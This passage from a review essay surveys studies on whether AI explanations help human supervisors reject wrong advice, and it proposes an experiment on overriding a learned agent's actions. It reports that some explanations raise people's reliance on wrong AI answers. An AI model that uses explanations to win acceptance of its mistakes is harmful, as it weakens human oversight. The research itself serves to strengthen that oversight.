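People who read contrasts with the predicted choice learned significantly more about choosing exercises than people who read ordinary explanations. But none of the contrasts significantly changed how often people followed wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people with its help were right 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without it.

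Buçinca and colleagues offer two reasons. First, whenever the AI was wrong, the foil they had chosen for it was an even worse exercise, so people compared two bad options and took the better one. This could also happen to a supervisor whose tool takes its foils from a flawed agent's own ranking. Second, some people had already committed to an answer, which earlier studies had found makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. But here the explanation gave reasons against their answer, which may have persuaded them to give it up.

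Explanations can also raise overall accuracy without helping people spot mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI gave them advice based on photographs and specifications, and its accuracy was set at exactly 75 per cent. Some people also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

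People who saw only the advice were right 61.8 per cent of the time, and people who saw everything were right 66.9 per cent. The second group did better mostly because they were more willing to agree with the advice. They overrode right advice less often (22.6 against 32.2 per cent), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 against 43.8 per cent). Their d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was only slightly higher (0.38 against 0.31). Both groups would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have made them right 75 per cent of the time.

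The separate verdicts did the clearest harm, reducing overrides of wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent (p = 0.04). People took agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was not a sign of this. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice but had no significant effect on overrides of wrong advice.

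In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, mostly when those predictions were wrong, and accuracy barely changed.

### Explanations that help people say no

Explanations seem more likely to help when they contain something that could count against the advice. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources.

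Another approach is to present the case both for and against the advice. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read why a claim might be true and why it might be false relied less on a language model when it was wrong, but they were not significantly better at checking facts than people using a search engine.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this on hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Their participants had finished high school and could follow an explanation, but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of which were wrong. The d′ values in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

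| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Cases for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

The figures from Palod and colleagues don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and people who saw the full reasoning told them apart about as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation did make people more cautious than the full reasoning did, which is useful when accepting a mistake is worse than rejecting a good answer. Acceptance of wrong answers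 fell from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent, but each group had only 25 people, so even this benefit is uncertain.

A two-sided explanation also differs from a why-not explanation in that it gives reasons against the AI's answer without having to name a better one. By contrast, the ship's tool and Buçinca and colleagues' explanations mainly gave reasons why the AI's choice was better than the foil. A supervisor who asks "why didn't it brake?" needs to know both how braking would have been better and how it would have been worse.

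Research on decision aids for uncrewed vehicles is more encouraging. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes experiments in which showing people more about how an aid reached its advice led them to accept more of its correct proposals and reject more of its incorrect ones. In these tasks, people can compare the vehicles for themselves, so the extra information may help them check the advice.

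### Less time and less checking

A supervisor may not have time to check an agent's decisions. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's choice of vehicle. People caught fewer of the aid's mistakes when they had 12 seconds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, time pressure raised a measure of reliance on AI advice from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced participants relied on the advice less.

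More time doesn't necessarily help people tell right advice from wrong. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to reject the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This may be because harder cases take longer, so it doesn't prove that thinking longer made people more sceptical. Higher stakes did not clearly help either, and if anything, people deferred to the AI more when it was wrong.

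A supervisor can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the agent's advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people could check an aid's advice with a calculator, for a small penalty. When the aid showed more of its reasoning, they used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. A supervisor on a ship might likewise read that the proposed course passes further from a ferry and not check the radar to confirm it.

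The effect on workload depends on whether the explanation adds to the person's work or replaces some of it. The deck officers had to read it while also watching the traffic. But Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that people choosing between vehicles decided faster and reported less workload when they had more information. The information probably spared them some of the work of comparing the vehicles. It improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

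### What a supervision experiment should measure

No study described here tested whether why-not explanations help people override a learned agent's bad actions under time pressure. An experiment could test this using the format of *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in which an aid recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as an alternative. The aid is more reliable for some participants than for others. In the new experiment, Plan A would be the agent's action and Plan B would be the foil.

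The agent should be right a known proportion of the time, because overall accuracy depends heavily on that proportion. The table applies the acceptance rates from Mishra and colleagues' study to other proportions, assuming people would behave the same way.

| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy with advice only | Accuracy with explanations and separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66.6% | 75.3% |
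| 75% (the actual study) | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| 25% | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The same display looks excellent with a reliable agent and harmful with an unreliable one, even though it makes people miss a larger share of the mistakes in every row. Researchers should therefore report both the share of wrong actions that people override and the share of right actions that they override. They should also test a condition in which errors are rare, since a real supervisor may see hundreds of good decisions before a bad one and stop watching closely.

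Someone other than the agent has to decide which actions are wrong. If the researchers used the motorway agent's own reward, cutting in sharply would count as a good action, and a supervisor who prevented it would lose points. The wrong actions should also be ones the agent learned in training, since planted ones can be easier to spot.

The time limit should reflect the real task, and the experiment should record when each override comes, because braking after a collision can't prevent it. The experiment should also handle a missed deadline as the real system would. A ship's system may wait for approval, but a car keeps moving, so in a driving experiment, failing to answer in time has to count as accepting the agent's action. The researchers should also simulate what happens after each override, since a supervisor can be right to reject the agent's action and then do something worse.

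To test whether the contrast itself helps, the researchers would need at least four groups: one with no explanation, one with a short explanation without a foil, one with a why-not answer that only defends the agent's action, and one with a why-not answer that also gives the foil's advantages. When the agent is wrong, the foil should be right in some trials and wrong in others, so that the supervisor sometimes has to reject both actions.
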